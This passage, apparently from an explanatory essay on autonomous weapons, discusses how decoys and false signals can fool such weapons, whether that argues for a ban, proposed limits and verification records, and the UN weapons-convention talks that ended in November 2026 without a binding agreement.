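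A weapon that can be fooled may still be lawful under these rules, depending on what its users know and where it will search. If reports from the front show that heaters attract a drone, its users can no longer rely on a low error rate from tests without decoys. Continuing to use it over an empty training ground may waste ammunition without endangering civilians. Sending it over a town, where stoves and parked cars produce similar heat, would be much harder to justify. If the users can no longer direct it at a specific military target there, the attack would be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

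Commanders can often reduce the danger without new technology by narrowing the search area, shortening the flight or requiring human approval for attacks near civilians. A setting that stops the weapon from attacking when sensor input looks unfamiliar can also help.

Those who deceive a weapon also have duties. A crew may launch chaff to save its ship, even at some risk that the missile will turn towards a merchant vessel, but it may not deliberately use civilians as a shield. Transmitting a warship's identity from beside a ferry to draw an attack onto the ferry would be far worse than an ordinary ruse, and the sender could share responsibility for any deaths with those who launched the weapon.

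### An argument from deception to a ban

Some opponents of autonomous weapons cite deception as a reason to ban them, because they expect people facing such weapons to try to mislead them. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft dropped sensors along jungle trails to detect movement. Communist soldiers got bombers to attack empty jungle by driving animals past the sensors, leaving bags of urine beside those that detected human scent and playing recordings of vehicles.

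A machine can fail in ways that its designers did not foresee and that people would not notice, and no test can cover every way of deceiving it. Because nobody controls the individual attack, the deception may stay hidden until the weapon has struck, and the weapon's speed leaves little chance to stop it. The weapon could waste ammunition, but it could also attack friendly troops or a hospital, an attack that an armed group might provoke for publicity. The proposed remedy is a treaty banning weapons that operate without meaningful human control.

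One reply is that people are deceived too. The Vietnam example supports this, because American analysts interpreted the sensor reports before the bombers attacked. Defenders of the ban can answer that a person may still notice something wrong, as Petrov did, and that one trick can fool every weapon with the same software. These arguments don't establish whether supervised or autonomous weapons make more mistakes when deceived. That would require testing both with the same decoys, information and time.

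Another reply is that limits on targets, place and duration may be enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes such limits for many autonomous weapons, along with human supervision and the ability to deactivate them. It wants to prohibit only those that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The CAPTOR mine, for instance, could attack a decoy with little danger to civilians. But the limits must not depend entirely on sensors that an enemy can deceive. If a drone is given a false position, a boundary in its software may not contain it, but a ten-minute fuel supply still limits how far it can fly.

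Amoroso and colleagues accept different rules for different weapons but ask for a precautionary approach, because an attack can abruptly make a predictable system unpredictable. They also note that a ban on machines deciding to attack people would not cover software that advises human operators, which an enemy can also deceive.

Self-interest gives some protection, since owners don't want to buy missiles that chase reflectors. But the owner pays for the missiles while bystanders suffer the mistaken attacks, so the weapons market won't correct both problems equally. The argument supports strict limits or a ban on weapons that search for long periods among civilians. It is weaker for a ship's gun that fires only at fast incoming objects while a crew watches, and Amoroso and colleagues themselves say such defensive systems are not considered problematic.

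### The United Nations talks after November 2026

The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without settling whether the planned instrument on autonomous weapons will be binding. The group of governmental experts will recommend the instrument's legal nature during its two-year mandate and could propose a binding protocol, according to Anews. The United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was still open.

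That falls short of what many governments wanted. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on binding rules, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, had set a deadline of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument in a General Assembly committee the month before.

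The convention's rules help explain the result. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, notes that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but it would not bind military powers that did not join.

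Deception makes it harder to settle what any agreement should contain. Amoroso and colleagues want states to make their best efforts to protect weapons against such attacks. They also say human control is hard to verify, because an inspector can't see it from outside and the owner can change the software after an inspection. They favour a "glass box" proposal, in which each weapon would securely record the operator's role in every attack. States would hand over the records if a treaty body had good reason to suspect a breach.

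If the records included the original sensor data, they could also help investigators find out whether a decoy or a false signal caused a mistaken attack. States would probably resist sharing that data, because it would show an enemy which deceptions work.
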